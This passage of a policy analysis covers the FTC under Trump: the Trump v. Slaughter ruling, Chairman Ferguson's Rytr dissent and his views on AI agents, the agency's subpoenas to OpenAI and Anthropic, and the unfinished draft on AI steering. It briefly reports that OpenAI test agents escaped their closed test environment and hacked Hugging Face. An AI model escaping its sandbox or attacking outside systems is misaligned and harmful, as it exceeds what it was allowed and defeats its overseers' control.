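Trump had fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He told them their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. The FTC Act allows a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump cited none of these. Slaughter won in the lower court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision about another fired FTC commissioner.

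On June 29, 2026, two days before the FTC released its AI draft, the Supreme Court overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress can't give this protection from removal to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, as Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains. A president can now dismiss an FTC commissioner over a policy disagreement.

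The ruling matters for the draft because Trump had ordered the FTC to write it. Ferguson could previously have concluded that no state law required deception and still kept his seat until his term ended, but the president can now replace a chairman whose conclusions he dislikes. Nothing suggests that Ferguson wanted to refuse the order. Commissioners also had little job security by the time Trump gave it in December 2025, because the Court had let Slaughter's removal stand while it considered the case. Justice Elena Kagan had warned in September 2025 that the president might "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

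Presidential control doesn't prove that the FTC will enforce the law unfairly. The Justice Department has never had leaders protected from removal, and it often brings sound cases. Courts would still decide whether a company had deceived anyone. The ruling also gives the next president the same control, so a Democratic president could direct the FTC to use the theory against Grok. That possibility gives conservatives who like the draft a practical reason to want neutral standards in it.

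The empty seats may matter just as much. A minority commissioner can't block a proposal but can publish a dissent that sets out its weak points. A later majority may adopt that dissent, as happened with Ferguson's in the Rytr case.

### Ferguson on Rytr and on AI agents

Rytr's writing assistant could generate product reviews with specific details the user never supplied. In 2024 the FTC accused the company of an unfair practice and of giving people the means to deceive others. Ferguson, then in the minority, dissented with Holyoak. He argued that an unfairness case requires proof of substantial injury that consumers can't avoid, and that the Commission was punishing a developer for what its customers might do.

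Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review old orders that burdened innovation. On December 22 the agency set aside the Rytr order on its own initiative, which Skadden says the FTC seems to have done only once or twice before in two decades. The Commission quoted Ferguson's warning against banning a tool "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud".

Ferguson applied the same caution to his own agency's staff in January 2025, when he objected to part of an FTC report on partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies. He thought the staff had begun to "speculate" about effects on competition. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* describes this as skepticism about applying consumer law to AI before anyone has shown harm.

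The July draft doesn't directly contradict the Rytr dissent. Any deception in the Rytr case would have come from the company's customers, while the draft holds a company responsible for what it does to its own product and tells its own customers. When the Commission dropped the Rytr order, it also said it would keep pursuing companies that mislead people about their AI. But the draft's central example is hypothetical, which is hard to reconcile with Ferguson's dislike of speculation.

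Ferguson appears to have said nothing in public about the draft since the July announcement, though he has talked about AI more generally. At Georgetown University on September 15, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name a company, but the week before, Anthropic's chief executive had asked for permission to coordinate a slower pace of development with competitors. Ferguson added that Trump would set the government's AI policy.

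Ferguson went further at a Reuters event on September 25. By then, agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. He said that existing laws should be tried before Congress writes new ones. He objected to language that treats AI agents as people, because it could help companies avoid responsibility. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does, he said, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan also quotes him as saying that "audit trails tell the real story", and advises companies to record who authorized each task and what limits applied.

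His point about tools is consistent with the Rytr dissent. A person who uses a writing program to fake reviews is responsible for the reviews, and a company whose own agents break into a website is responsible for the break-in. Responsibility is clear in the OpenAI case because the company built and ran the agents. It is less clear when a customer gives a vague instruction and the developer's training determines how the agent carries it out.

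The same principle, applied to chatbots, would cover both xAI's instructions for Grok and Anthropic's for Claude. It works less well for a slant that a model picks up from the people who rate its answers, because no one instructed the model to adopt it.

### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 30 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The investigation began before the OpenAI incident, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are a kind of subpoena. Each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to an anonymous source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent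 safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The source said the FTC also planned to make top executives testify. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but would not say more about the investigation (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

None of these reports mentions xAI. That would fit the pattern the critics predicted, but it could also be because the known incidents involved unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, which Trump has not attacked the way he has attacked Anthropic. A better test of even-handedness would be whether the FTC sends xAI the same questions if an xAI model does something similar.

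Ferguson's other job makes it harder for the FTC to look neutral. He co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a White House group on AI. In early October, a week before the subpoenas, the group called Anthropic's use of government systems "fraudulent" and responded by ordering all AI companies to report incidents immediately. Ferguson therefore helps lead both the agency investigating Anthropic and a political body that has publicly criticized the company. Anthropic could cite his two roles if it ever claimed retaliation, much as Media Matters cited the remarks of Ferguson's staff, though they don't show that the investigation is unjustified.

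The investigation is about safety, not ideology, so the FTC is not yet applying the July theory. But Curi reports that the demands also cover marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC would need the same marketing materials in a steering case to show what a company had promised. If the files contained a hidden political instruction, the agency could pursue that too.

The White House has also obtained new promises from the industry. Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the investigation became public one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory AI accord there. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the FTC can enforce such commitments. A company may be free to refuse a commitment, but once it makes one publicly, breaking it may be deceptive. Officials could therefore press companies to promise political neutrality and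 leave the FTC to punish those that fall short. The FTC would then no longer have to infer a promise from slogans, which is the draft's weakest step. But this approach would also raise the question in *Vullo* of whether the companies had promised freely.

### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have finalized, revised or withdrawn the draft. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), an entry in a database of technology rules, lists the draft's status after July 31 as "processing consultation". The FTC has not used the draft's theory in any public case.

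The FTC has not finalized the AI draft, though it issued its policy statement on disparate impact in August, a week after comments on the draft closed. It may be rewriting the draft in response to the objections, or it may have given priority to the safety incidents. Trump's order set no deadline after the one that passed in March.

A company that objects to the draft can't easily challenge it in court, because courts generally review only an agency's final actions. Even a final policy statement might not qualify, since it imposes no duty. The FTC, however, can already sue a company under Section 5 for steering.
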